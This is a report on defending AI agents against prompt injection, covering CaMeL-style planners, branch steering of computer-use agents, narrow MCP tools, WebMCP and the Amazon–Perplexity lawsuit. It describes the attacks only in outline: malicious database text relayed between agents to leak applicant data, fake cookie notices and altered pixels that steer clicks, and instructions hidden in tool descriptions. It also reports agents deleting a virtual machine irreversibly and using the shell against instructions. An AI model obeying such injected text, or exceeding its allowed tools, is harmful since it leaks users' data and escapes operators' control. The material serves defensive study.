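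Labels can also disappear when one agent gives instructions to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents, one that searched a database, one that sent messages and one that coordinated the other two. They asked the system to send a summary of some job applicants' details to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained malicious text. The coordinating agent put the summary, including this text, into its message to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treated the whole message as a trusted request and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

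Each of the three agents had kept to its own program, so testing them individually wouldn't have revealed the problem. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed it by sending instructions and data separately, so the receiving planner never sees the data. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL on its own, and never with the fix.

### What the design needs from its tools

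CaMeL's policies depend on tool calls whose arguments have fixed meanings, as in calls to the payment tool. The email policy can check the recipient against the report's permitted readers because every call to the email tool includes a recipient. Each tool must also do only what its description says, because the interpreter can't otherwise determine what a call will change.

The planner also needs to know the format of each tool's results, because it has to write a program that picks the right item out of a list of emails before it has seen any list. An ordinary agent can look at the result and adapt. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of the results to every tool in both of their benchmarks, as Debenedetti and colleagues had done for theirs. A developer needs to do this only once for each tool, and it is fairly easy for a tool that connects to one service.

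Finally, the interpreter must be able to trace each result to its source. GitHub's server suits CaMeL well here, because software can label an issue with the account that posted it and a file with the repository that holds it. A policy could then forbid private files in a public pull request, which would have stopped the leak of the user's salary. Unlike a limit of one repository per session, this policy would still let the agent work on two repositories at once. But if a user asks the agent to read the open issues and fix them, the planner can't write the steps in advance, because they depend on what strangers have written.

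### Why a screen breaks these assumptions

When an agent uses a mouse, CaMeL's planner can't specify where to click before the page is open. The bank's website might show a cookie notice or a login form, or the payment button might have moved since last week. Ordinary computer-use agents deal with this by looking at the screen before each action, but that exposes them to whatever text is on it, which CaMeL's planner must never see.

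The policies also stop working, because a click has no recipient or amount to check. A single screenshot of an inbox can contain the user's private draft, a stranger's email and an advert. If the interpreter gives the whole image one label, it has to mark everything in the image as both private and untrusted, and a strict policy would block almost anything the agent tried to do next.

Software can partly avoid the labelling problem in a browser by reading a page's underlying structure instead of an image of it. The system built by Wang and colleagues records the origin of each page the agent reads and tracks any data derived from that page.

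*SPIDES* (2026) presents a finer method that labels parts of a page separately. Its example is a shop page with a stranger's review and the customer's saved card details. SPIDES hides the review so that it can't influence the agent, and the card details until the agent asks to see them. After that, it restricts who may receive anything the agent writes.

Labeling content by author could separate the emails in an inbox, which the same-origin policy can't do. But the website has to supply the labels, and the user has to keep a list of sites they trust to label content honestly. A bank might make the effort, but most sites on the open web have no reason to. A screenshot of a desktop program contains only pixels, so it has nothing to attach labels to.

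### Planning every branch before looking at the screen

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for the planner to control a desktop without seeing it. The planner writes a program that covers all the screens it predicts the agent might meet. For the bank's website, the program might check for a cookie notice and close it, check for a login form and fill it in, and then look for the payment button. At each of these points, the reader looks at the screen and either answers a yes-or-no question or gives the position of a button. The yes-or-no answers determine which branch the program follows, but the planner never learns any of the reader's answers.

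These programs are much longer than the ones for narrow tools. The table gives the averages.

| | AgentDojo | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 39.7 |

About half of each computer-use plan consists of fallbacks that don't run on a given attempt, but they are necessary. The agent completed 35 of 60 tasks within three attempts using these longer plans, compared with 11 using a simpler planning method.

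Foerster and colleagues tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. They report that it keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. The defended agent completed 62 of 109 tasks, where the 109 appear to be those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence. But this counts every task that the agent completed at least once in five attempts. On the first attempt, it completed 31 of the 109, or 28.4%.

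The higher figure is reasonable for a task such as formatting a document, since the user can throw away four bad versions. It is misleading for a payment, where a failed attempt may already have sent money to the wrong supplier. The baseline is also low, because Foerster and colleagues allowed the undefended Claude only 15 steps per task. It completed 37.7% of OSWorld with 15 steps, compared with a published 58.1% with 50.

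The other headline result, an improvement of up to 19% for small models, has a similar explanation. UI-TARS, a small open-source model, scored 24.4% without the defence and 29.0% with it, but the defended version was given three attempts. On first attempts alone, it scored about 22%. It also used a much more capable model for planning.

The results are still better than one might expect when the planner never looks at the screen. On the same 60 tasks, success within five attempts ranged only from 65% to 68% across three quite different screen-reading models, but it varied greatly with the choice of planner. The planners tested date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

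*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduced FIDES, a system that lets the planner adjust its program as it goes. FIDES calls the planner again after each step while hiding untrusted content from it. The paper reports only a modest loss of completed tasks on AgentDojo. When Foerster and colleagues adapted FIDES for desktop use, it was about as successful as their version of CaMeL, but it used 29.6 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as an undefended agent, compared with 1.88 times for CaMeL.

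### Steering an agent down a permitted branch

Even on a desktop, text on the screen can't add a step to the planner's program. But a false answer from the reader can make the program take the wrong branch or click in the wrong place. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering.

In the main demonstration, an advert disguised as a cookie notice got the agent to click through to a site the attacker controlled. The program contained a step for closing cookie notices, as almost every plan for the web does, and the agent carried it out exactly. In another, small changes to an advert's pixels distorted the reader's answer, but the answer looked legitimate because the position and explanation it gave seemed to fit what the program had asked the reader to find.

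Foerster and colleagues tried two checks, comparing the reader's answers with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm them. The first check stopped the fake cookie notice in one advert format but not in another. Neither check stopped the altered pixels, even when the researchers made the second model so cautious that it often raised false alarms. With the second model, the agent used 6.57 times as many tokens as an undefended one.

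The demonstrations assumed an attacker who knew the user's task and could roughly predict the plan. That is realistic for a cookie notice, which agents encounter constantly. Diverting a bank transfer would be harder, because the attacker would probably have to produce several false answers in a row that fit the plan. With the payment tool, however, the same false answer would only change a payee or an amount, and the firm's rule would check both. Foerster and colleagues tested without any policies, and suggest that future work translate clicks into actions that a policy could check.

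A person can read an explicit plan before it runs. This might be a useful check, since Claude Code's users rejected plans far more often than individual permission requests. However, few people would read 213 lines of code with 40 branches before allowing an agent to pay an invoice.

### Trading flexibility for guarantees

CaMeL is one of several designs that give up some of an agent's freedom for security. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who include some of CaMeL's designers, describe six. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The five that limit the influence of outside text are described below, roughly from most restrictive to most flexible.

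| Design | How the agent works | What outside text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing the agent does |
| Map-reduce | Uses a separate model for each document, which returns a restricted answer such as yes or no | The answer about that document |
| Plan-then-execute | Fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything | The data in those calls |
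| Dual LLM | Plans with one model and reads with another | The values the reader returns |
| Code-then-execute, as in CaMeL | Writes a program that can branch | The values, and the branch the program takes |

The sixth design removes the user's message before the agent writes its reply, which protects a company from customers who might try to manipulate its chatbot.

An action selector can direct a customer to the right settings page, but it can't summarise an email because it doesn't read emails. CaMeL, at the flexible end of these designs, can handle most of what people ask of an office assistant, but it needs policies to control the data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to be able to give any reliable guarantees while they depend on the current kind of language model. Foerster and colleagues have since shown that one guarantee, that outside text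 can't add steps to the plan, can extend to a desktop. But there is still no dependable check on where the agent clicks, which supports Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' doubt.

The choice of design therefore depends on the task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that searches a folder for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. If one model reads all the files and also sends the email, instructions in a malicious file could make it send other documents to an attacker. In the map-reduce version, a separate model looks at each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can then only get itself forwarded to the accounts department, which the attacker could also have achieved with a real invoice.

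## Replacing the browser with many narrow tools

CaMeL and simple spending rules both work best with narrow tools, so a firm might take away its agents' browser and give them only narrow tools. Someone would then have to build a tool for everything the agents need to do, and the agents would have to find the right one each time. Researchers tested both requirements in 2025, with models that are now old. Google and Microsoft have since proposed that websites supply the tools.

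### An office with 18,505 tools

*TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) simulates a small software company in which language models play the agent's colleagues. The company uses five real services: GitLab for code, RocketChat for messages, ownCloud for files, Plane for managing projects, and Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing platform. The researchers, from Brown University and Microsoft, converted the services' operations into 18,505 tools, of which 16,837 are for Azure.

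Six models attempted 175 office tasks in three ways: with a text-based browser, with a short list of tools that the researchers had picked for each task (6.5 on average), and with a search function that could find any of the tools.

| | Browser | Searching for tools | Hand-picked tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, average of six models | 29% | 35% | 43% |
| Tasks completed by GPT-5 | 40% | 42% | 45% |
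| Tasks completed by GPT-5-mini | 25% | 23% | 39% |
| Average cost per task | $4.18 | $2.12 | $1.89 |

Tools were cheaper than the browser for every model, because a browser agent has to read whole pages, whereas a tool returns only what the agent asked for. The gain in completed tasks varied much more between models. GPT-5, the strongest model with a browser, completed 70 tasks with the browser and 78 with hand-picked tools, so a better model may get less benefit from replacing the browser. Newer models would probably do better in all three settings, and the gaps between the settings may be different.

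The comparison also favours tools in one respect, because the researchers made sure that the tools could complete every task, which nobody has done for a real office's tasks.

### Finding the right tool

Esfandiarpoor and colleagues found that a list of all 18,505 tools didn't fit in the context window of any model they tested. Even at 100 tokens each, the descriptions would take up about 1.9 million tokens. Their agent instead writes a short query, such as "send a message", and ordinary software returns the tools whose descriptions are closest in meaning.

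Searching with the wording of the task found only 16% of the hand-picked tools among the first 20 results, because a request to fix a broken app has little in common with the description of a tool that lists an app's identities. Agents that wrote their own queries found between 33% and 70%. Stronger models also used one tool to discover the next. For example, after finding a tool for sending messages that required a username, an agent might search for a tool to look one up.

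Few of the failures, however, came from missing the right tools. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues examined 24 tasks that GPT-4.1 completed with hand-picked tools but failed when it had to search for them. It missed the necessary tools in only three. In 12 it found them but then ignored part of its instructions, for instance by deleting only some of the code repositories when the user wanted all of them deleted. In eight it drifted from the task after finding a tool that seemed relevant, for instance by posting a message in a channel when it should have sent a direct message. The researchers suspect that the extra text from searching made the model worse at following instructions.

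The channel example also matters for security. Both tools send messages and both calls are valid, but choosing the wrong tool shows a private message to everyone in the channel.

The Azure tasks were harder. The best three models completed nine of ten simple tasks, such as adding a tag to a resource, but no model completed more than one of the seven complex ones. In one of these, a to-do list app had stopped loading because its database was set to the wrong version. GPT-5 never found the tool for reading the app's logs and kept changing password settings, even though it wrote in its reasoning that it had no evidence that they were the problem. Claude Opus 4.1 identified the version problem but changed the app's settings instead of the database's. No browser agent attempted the Azure tasks, so these failures don't show that a browser agent would have done better.

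### Thousands of narrow tools make a broad agent

An agent with tools for everything Azure can do has an enormous action space, even if each tool does only one thing. In one test, GPT-5 mistakenly deleted a virtual machine and couldn't undo the deletion. An operator could have prevented this by blocking the deletion tools by name, which is far simpler than stopping an agent from deleting things through a browser. But the block would also have prevented one of the legitimate tasks, which was to delete a resource.

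Some of the tools are themselves broad. The researchers' own solution to a backup task uses a tool that starts a container on Azure and runs a program the agent wrote. Other tools return storage keys or login details. An operator who took away an agent's shell but left it these tools would have restricted the agent less than it seemed. Some tools take up to 39 arguments, so a rule for their use could be much longer than one that covers only a payee and an amount.

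The agents in this experiment lost the browser but kept a shell, a Python interpreter, a file editor and a function for fetching web pages. They needed some of these because the 11 ownCloud tools only handle basic file operations such as uploading and downloading, so an agent that had to edit a spreadsheet often did it in Python. On the Azure tasks, GPT-4.1 and o3 often used the command line despite clear instructions to use the narrow tools. TheMCPCompany therefore shows that narrow tools can replace a browser in an office like this one, but it doesn't test whether they can replace all general-purpose tools.

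Its most useful result for security is in the last column of the table. Every model completed the most tasks, at the lowest cost, when it had the fewest service tools. The short list helped the agent by removing distractions, although people usually present least privilege as a sacrifice of usefulness.

This approach required someone to know the task in advance. The researchers split each task into smaller jobs, many of which recurred across tasks, and identified the tools for each job only once. For GitLab, they had GPT-4.1 write a program for each job, ran it to check that it worked, and noted which operations it used. A firm could do the same for recurring work by letting an agent with broad access do the job on a test copy, then granting the real agent only the operations the job needed.

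### When the tool doesn't exist

In a second experiment, narrow tools did worse than general ones. In *MCPWorld*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 201 tasks in ten open-source desktop programs, including the code editor VS Code and the 3D graphics program Blender. One version of the agent used the screen, mouse and keyboard, another used only the tools in each program's MCP server, and a third had both. The table sorts the tasks by how many steps a person needed to do them on screen.

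| Steps for a person | Screen only | Tools only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 90.4% | 63.0% | 90.4% |
| 5 to 10 | 72.3% | 51.8% | 74.7% |
| More than 10 | 35.6% | 40.0% | 51.1% |
| All tasks | 70.7% | 53.2% | 75.1% |

Yan and colleagues' study differs from TheMCPCompany mainly in coverage, because it used existing MCP servers, which often lacked a function the task needed. Missing functions accounted for 48% of the tools-only agent's failures, or about 23% of all its tasks. If it had succeeded at all of these, it would have completed about 76% of the tasks, roughly as many as the agent with both tools and a browser.

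On the longest tasks, the tools-only agent did slightly better than the screen agent, even though its tools lacked some functions. One tool call can replace many clicks, each of which could go wrong. But there were only 45 of these tasks, and the agents' results differed by two tasks.

Despite its label, the "screen only" agent could also run shell commands, which the tools-only agent couldn't, so some of the screen agent's advantage may come from the shell. On the other hand, the five-minute limit on each attempt caused 19% of the screen agent's failures and none of the tools-only agent's. A faster model would fail fewer tasks because of the limit.

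Yan and colleagues' figures show a small gain on the medium tasks when tools were added to the screen agent, although they write that the tools hurt it and suspect the long tool descriptions were the cause. This experiment is therefore poor evidence that long tool lists confuse a model. GPT-4.1's behaviour in TheMCPCompany is better evidence.

### Websites that declare their own tools

No operator can build a tool for every website, and many services have no usable API. Even in TheMCPCompany, two of the five services lacked a comprehensive API, and the researchers had to write some of the tools by hand.

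WebMCP, a proposal by engineers at Google and Microsoft, would let websites declare a list of tools that an agent in the visitor's browser can call instead of clicking. Despite its name, WebMCP doesn't use the Model Context Protocol, though it borrows ideas from it.

To register a tool, a page's own code calls a function named registerTool and supplies a name, a plain-language description, a schema for the arguments, and the code to run when an agent calls the tool (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026, *Imperative API*). A site can instead add a few labels to an ordinary web form, and the browser works out the schema from the form's fields.

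Suppose the bank registers a payment tool that takes a payee and an amount. When the firm's agent calls it, the browser runs the bank's code in the open page, using the bookkeeper's logged-in session. Because the call includes the amount, the firm could apply its 100-pound rule on the bank's website almost as easily as with its own payment tool, if the agent's developer allows such rules.

The site can also attach hints to a tool. One marks the tool as read-only. Another indicates that its output may include text from untrusted sources, such as customer reviews. A third marks actions as consequential, such as transferring money or deleting data, so that the browser can prompt the user first.

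### What the browser can and can't check

*WebMCP*, a draft specification from the Web Machine Learning Community Group, sets some limits that don't depend on the agent. By default, an advert embedded in the bank's page can't register tools, and other websites can't see or call the bank's tools unless the bank names those sites. The browser must also reject a tool with an empty description, a name already in use or an unusable schema.

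But the browser can't check that a tool does what its description claims. hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics* quotes the team behind WebKit, Safari's browser engine, who object that the specification itself offers "no guarantee that a WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior."

WebMCP tools differ from the payment tool mainly in who writes them. The operator wrote the payment tool, or chose someone trustworthy to write it, whereas a website's owner writes its WebMCP tools, and on the open web that owner may be the attacker. A dishonest shop could describe a tool as adding goods to the basket, label it as read-only, and have it place an order. In its security guidance, Google (2026) advises agent developers to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or hint clearly states otherwise. That is a sensible default, but it still relies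 on the site to describe and label its read-only tools honestly. A page can also add and remove tools while it is open, so the list may change after someone has reviewed it.

This hardly matters for the bank, which already holds the firm's money and has no need to trick the firm's agent. An operator could use WebMCP only on a list of sites whose declarations it trusts, but this excludes most of the open web.

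Prompt injection also remains a risk. A malicious site can hide instructions in a tool's name, description or parameters, which the agent reads to decide whether to use the tool. A legitimate site can return text written by someone else, such as a user comment, in a tool's output. Google recommends much the same defences as for other browser agents, plus a limit on how much text the agent accepts from a tool. In its advice to websites, Google (2026) suggests keeping each description to 500 characters and each output to 1,500. Shorter texts limit what an attacker can write, but an instruction to send an email fits easily in 500 characters.

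A site can also use a declared tool to collect private information by listing that information among the tool's arguments. W3C's *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* gives the example of an agent shopping for a dress. The user never gave a size, but the agent knew it from earlier conversations and supplied it. This is convenient when the shop needs the size. But another shop could add arguments for the user's age, employer and home address, and the agent might fill them in. The call would be valid, and no text on the page would have told the agent to do anything unusual.

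### Where WebMCP stands

Websites can try WebMCP but can't yet rely on it. Google's Chrome team released an early preview in February 2026, according to the W3C Community Group. Since version 149, Chrome has offered an origin trial, which lets sites that sign up use the feature with ordinary visitors. Google has provisionally scheduled a desktop release for version 157. Microsoft's *WebMCP* page lists a similar trial in Edge that expires on November 17, 2026.

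The WebMCP specification is a draft from a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, and is not itself a standard. Apple's Safari team formally opposed it in June. Grigsby (2026) reports in *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* that the team argues that sites agents find hard to use should describe their buttons and forms better in HTML, which would also help people who use screen readers. On its browser-support page *document.modelContext*, Web Platform DX judged WebMCP in its current form very unlikely to be supported across the major browsers. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has since been discussing changes that might win its support.

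The W3C's Technical Architecture Group has been reviewing WebMCP since June. W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026) shows that the group had not reached a decision by October 26. The group sees value in WebMCP because current agents are slow and brittle on ordinary pages, but it worries about a "web for agents" whose functions people can't see or reach by the usual means.

Members of the group also disagree with WebMCP's designers about security. Dominic Farolino of Google argues that agents already browse the web and type private data into the wrong sites, so the fix belongs in the agents, not in WebMCP. Matthew Atkinson, one of the reviewers, replies that adding a feature for agents to the web before these problems are solved makes matters worse. Farolino is right that WebMCP didn't create the risk. But if WebMCP makes browser agents faster and more reliable, many more people may use them, which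 supports Atkinson's caution.

The evidence on speed comes mostly from supporters of narrow tools. Idan Levin, whose company ran a benchmark in 2026, reports that agents working from a page's structure used about five to ten times as many tokens as agents calling WebMCP tools and took four to five times as long. TheMCPCompany found smaller savings, and neither result is evidence about safety.

Farolino reports that sites in Chrome's trial had registered tools about 172 million times with their own code and about 20,000 times through labelled forms. These totals don't show how many sites take part, because a page registers its tools again each time someone opens it. A few large platforms could account for many of the registrations, and one participant in the review describes deploying WebMCP across many Shopify storefronts.

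Most importantly for control, an agent can't use WebMCP without a browser. According to Google (2026), an agent must visit a site to find out whether it has any tools. If the site doesn't declare the tool the agent needs, the agent can go back to clicking. An operator gets the security of narrow tools only by forbidding clicking, and the agent will then fail whenever a site lacks the tool it needs, as happened in MCPWorld.

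### Programs that call the tools

Even when every necessary tool exists, calling them one by one can be wasteful. Suppose the firm wants to know how much it owes on 400 unpaid invoices. With ordinary tool calls, the text of all 400 passes through the model, which must add up the amounts correctly.

In November 2025 Anthropic described an alternative, called code execution with MCP, in which the agent writes a program that calls the tools. The program fetches the invoices and adds the amounts, and the model reads only the total. The agent can also look up a tool's description when needed instead of loading every description at the start. This saves tokens, but it again gives the agent a general-purpose tool, with the risks described for coding agents.

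The operator keeps control if the program runs in a sandbox where it can only call the listed tools. The 100-pound rule then applies to every call, as it would in a CaMeL program. If the program has internet access and the tools' passwords, it can contact the services directly and bypass every rule.

A person can no longer practically approve each call, though, because a program can make 400 in a few seconds. The operator would need limits that software can enforce without a person, such as a daily total.

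### Which tasks can do without a browser

Narrow tools can most easily replace the browser for recurring work on a few services with good APIs. A firm that pays known suppliers, sorts bug reports or books meeting rooms can list the necessary operations in advance, and TheMCPCompany suggests that a short list would make the agent cheaper and more reliable. The main drawback is the work of setting up the tools and handling exceptions, such as a new supplier, by hand.

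An agent that only needs to read the open web for research can also be given narrower tools without losing much. A search tool and a page reader can replace the browser, and the agent can work without the user's logins or private documents, much like Meta's research assistant.

Other work is harder to do with narrow tools. Nobody can list the tools needed to repair a broken app before knowing what is wrong with it, and coding agents still need to run programs. When a desktop program's tools are incomplete, the agent needs to use the screen for whatever they don't cover. Agents also need a browser for one-off errands on unfamiliar websites, because building a tool would take longer than doing the errand.

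Many jobs contain both kinds of work, and the firm can separate them. Suppose a supplier has no API and publishes its invoices only on its website, behind a login. The agent needs a browser to collect them, but the firm can give that browser only the login for the supplier's site. The agent can then pass the payee and the amount to the payment tool. Even if a page on the supplier's site misled the agent, the agent couldn't use that browser to get around the payment tool's limit.

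## Amazon against Perplexity: an agent on a site that objects

Users and developers apply most of the controls on agents, but a website's owner may not want agents logging in, however carefully users have limited them. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the agent off its site, then sued the company in November 2025.

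No court has yet given a final ruling. In August 2026 an appeals court found that Amazon would probably fail to show that Perplexity had broken anti-hacking law, because the customers, rather than Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. The court left open whether Amazon could win on other grounds, and the amended lawsuit continues.

### What an API lets an owner do

Suppose the supplier offers its invoices through an API. It gives each customer's program a key, a secret string that the program sends with every request. The supplier's software can then recognise the firm's agent, count its requests and decide which operations to allow. For instance, it could let the agent download invoices but not change the delivery address, and limit it to 60 requests a minute.

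An agent that works in the bookkeeper's browser has no key of its own, only the bookkeeper's login.

| What the owner wants to do | Agent with an API key | Agent in a user's browser |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the caller | The key identifies the program | The login identifies only the user |
| Stop the agent | Revoke the key | Detect the agent, or suspend the user's account |
| Limit its speed | Set a limit for the key | Set a limit that also applies to the user |
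| Restrict what it can do | Leave operations out of the key's permissions | Remove the same functions from the user's account |
| Review what it did | Read the log for that key | Read a log that mixes the agent's actions with the user's |

Limits on the account itself, such as the bank's 100-pound limit, still work, but they restrict the customer as much as the agent.

A site owner who wants to treat agents and human customers differently has to tell them apart. Browsers send a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software, with each request. An agent could use it to identify itself, but its developer can put any text there. The owner can also look for unusual behaviour, such as filling in a form in a fraction of a second. However, a developer can slow the agent down, and a strict filter would block some human customers because password managers also fill in forms instantly.

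WebMCP doesn't solve this problem, because an agent can ignore a site's declared tools and click.

A company can also shut out a competitor by refusing it an API key or by offering no API at all, but users can get around that decision with a browser. A large part of the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity is about whether users should be able to do this.

### How Comet shops on Amazon

Comet runs on the user's own computer. *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, describes how Comet's agent, the Assistant, works. When a user asks for a product, the browser loads a page from Amazon, and the Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back an instruction, such as where to click, and the Assistant carries it out on the page. Amazon's servers communicate only with the user's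 browser.

Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products wouldn't have permission to use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. Amazon also tried technical blocks and sent a formal letter demanding that Perplexity stop, but the Assistant kept shopping there.

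Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports that Amazon alleges Perplexity disguised the agent as Google's Chrome browser. Identifying as Chrome is weak evidence of intent to deceive, because Comet is built on the same open-source code as Chrome, and other browsers built on that code also identify themselves as Chrome. Perplexity's refusal to add an identifier when Amazon wanted one is better evidence that it meant the agent to go unrecognised.

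Perplexity had a good reason to refuse to identify its agent, since Amazon would have used the identifier to block the agent. But Amazon can reasonably object that, without an identifier, it doesn't know who is using its store.

### Amazon's case

Amazon brought its claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal law, and a similar California law. Under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, or beyond its authorisation, and obtained information. It also had to show at least $5,000 in damages. *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot* (Konnath, 2026) quotes Amazon calling Comet "a textbook violation".

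The security argument doesn't depend on that law. A customer who lets an agent into an Amazon account gives it access to saved addresses and past orders, and lets it spend money. The Assistant sends Perplexity's servers screenshots that could include any of this information, and Amazon can't check how Perplexity protects it. Security researchers have also hijacked Comet. If an agent orders the wrong thing, the customer will probably ask Amazon for a refund, and Amazon's records may not show whether the customer or the agent placed the order.

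A customer's permission doesn't fully answer Amazon's objection, because the customer can't accept risks on Amazon's behalf. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison supports requiring agents to be open about who is ordering. It is a weaker argument for excluding Comet, because the customer buys directly from Amazon with their own account.

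### Perplexity's case

Perplexity argues that the Assistant does what its user tells it to, and that Perplexity's own computers never access Amazon's. According to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser's autofill, which enters a saved address or card number for the user. Amazon replied that the Assistant isn't a passive feature, because Perplexity's servers send it instructions for navigating the site. Amazon is right that autofill doesn't choose where to click, but a user who asks for a particular product still decides more about the visit than Perplexity does.

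Perplexity also makes an argument about competition. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and earns money from advertising. Perplexity called the lawsuit a "bald attempt" to stop customers using Comet because agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising", according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. If a shop can exclude every agent except its own, customers can't choose an assistant that compares the shop's prices with a competitor's.

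Amazon would have a commercial reason to block Comet even if the agent were perfectly secure, so customers can't rely on Amazon's word about which agents are dangerous. Its security concerns may still be valid.

Several civil liberties groups supported Perplexity because they feared how Amazon's reading of the law would affect other software. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that journalists and researchers study online platforms with automated tools, and that users often volunteer access to their accounts for this. If a platform's objection could make such access a crime, the platform could stop people from investigating it.

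### What the courts have decided

The rulings up to September 2026 concerned a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. To get one, Amazon had to show, among other things, that it was likely to win.

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | District court | Ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of customers' accounts |
| March 2026 | Ninth Circuit appeals court | Put the order on hold during the appeal |
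| August 4, 2026 | Ninth Circuit | Cancelled the order |
| September 10, 2026 | Ninth Circuit | Rejected Amazon's attempt to restore the ban |
| By December 1, 2026 | District court | Dismissed parts of the amended lawsuit and let others proceed |

Judge Maxine Chesney of the district court thought the question was close but sided with Amazon. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. On this view, the agent needed permission from both the user and Amazon. She also ordered Perplexity to destroy its copies of Amazon's data. She refused Perplexity's request that Amazon put up a $1 billion bond to cover Perplexity's losses if the order proved wrong, as PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports.

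At the appeal hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, according to Stockopedia. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, which matters because the law covers only intentional access.

The panel avoided that question by finding that Perplexity hadn't accessed anything. It found that Perplexity's servers didn't communicate directly with Amazon's, and that the user, not Perplexity, used the Assistant as a tool to gain access. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the panel's view that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person", so the Assistant couldn't be the one breaking the law either.

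The law's use in criminal cases, where courts resolve ambiguities in favour of the accused, further supported this result. The panel worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary customers criminals for using an agent. Judge Milan Smith also wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

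The panel limited its ruling to the meaning of "access" in the two computer-crime laws, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Amazon could still try claims based on contract or on interference with its property. The panel did not hold that users have a right to take agents wherever they like, and it did not decide whether Comet is safe or whether Perplexity should have identified it.

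### Why the location of the browser matters

The August ruling depends on how Comet is built. Wilson Sonsini advises agent developers to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the sites their agents use. A company that runs the browser on its own servers might therefore be liable where Perplexity was not, even if the user gave the same instruction and received the same product.

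This gives developers a reason to choose the design that site owners find harder to control. A site can often recognise the network addresses of a company's data centre and block them together, but requests from thousands of customers' homes look like ordinary shopping. The local design also helps users, whose logins can stay on their own computers, but it leaves site owners with less information.

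The dispute about Perplexity's own role has since reopened. In its amended complaint of September 21, Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). If Amazon can prove that Perplexity's computers did more than the panel believed, the August reasoning may not protect Perplexity.

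Perplexity asked Judge Chesney to dismiss the amended lawsuit. At a hearing on November 20, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). Perplexity can't attribute those actions to a customer, because its employees act for the company. By December 1, the judge had trimmed the lawsuit but allowed claims about the assistant's use on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). This means only that Amazon could win those claims if it proves what it alleges.

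### Enforcing terms on customers

The appeals court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon used those terms in September 2026 when it blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon's store from Muse. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions they had agreed to.

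Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, yet Amazon evidently recognised it well enough to block it. An agent that doesn't identify itself can therefore sometimes be told apart from a customer, although Amazon's earlier blocks had failed to keep Comet out. Constantin doesn't report how many human shoppers Amazon blocked by mistake, or how many Muse sessions got through.

Amazon also objects that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says Muse keeps them in secure storage and can use them without seeing them, which would make it harder for a malicious page to get the agent to reveal a password. But once logged in, the agent can still do anything the account allows.

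Amazon has a clear contract claim against its customers, who accepted the terms, and a less direct one against the company that built the agent. In a comment published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman worries that sites will write more and more such barriers. People might then have to check the terms of every service they visit, or risk breaking them by accident. Goldman also acknowledges that Amazon had plainly said it didn't want these agents, and that site owners need some power to refuse visitors to repel attacks, but he thinks owners will claim more of that power than they should have.

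Suspending customers who use an agent would be a crude way to control it. The store would lose their business, and the agent's developer could keep serving everyone else.

### Signed requests and agent IDs

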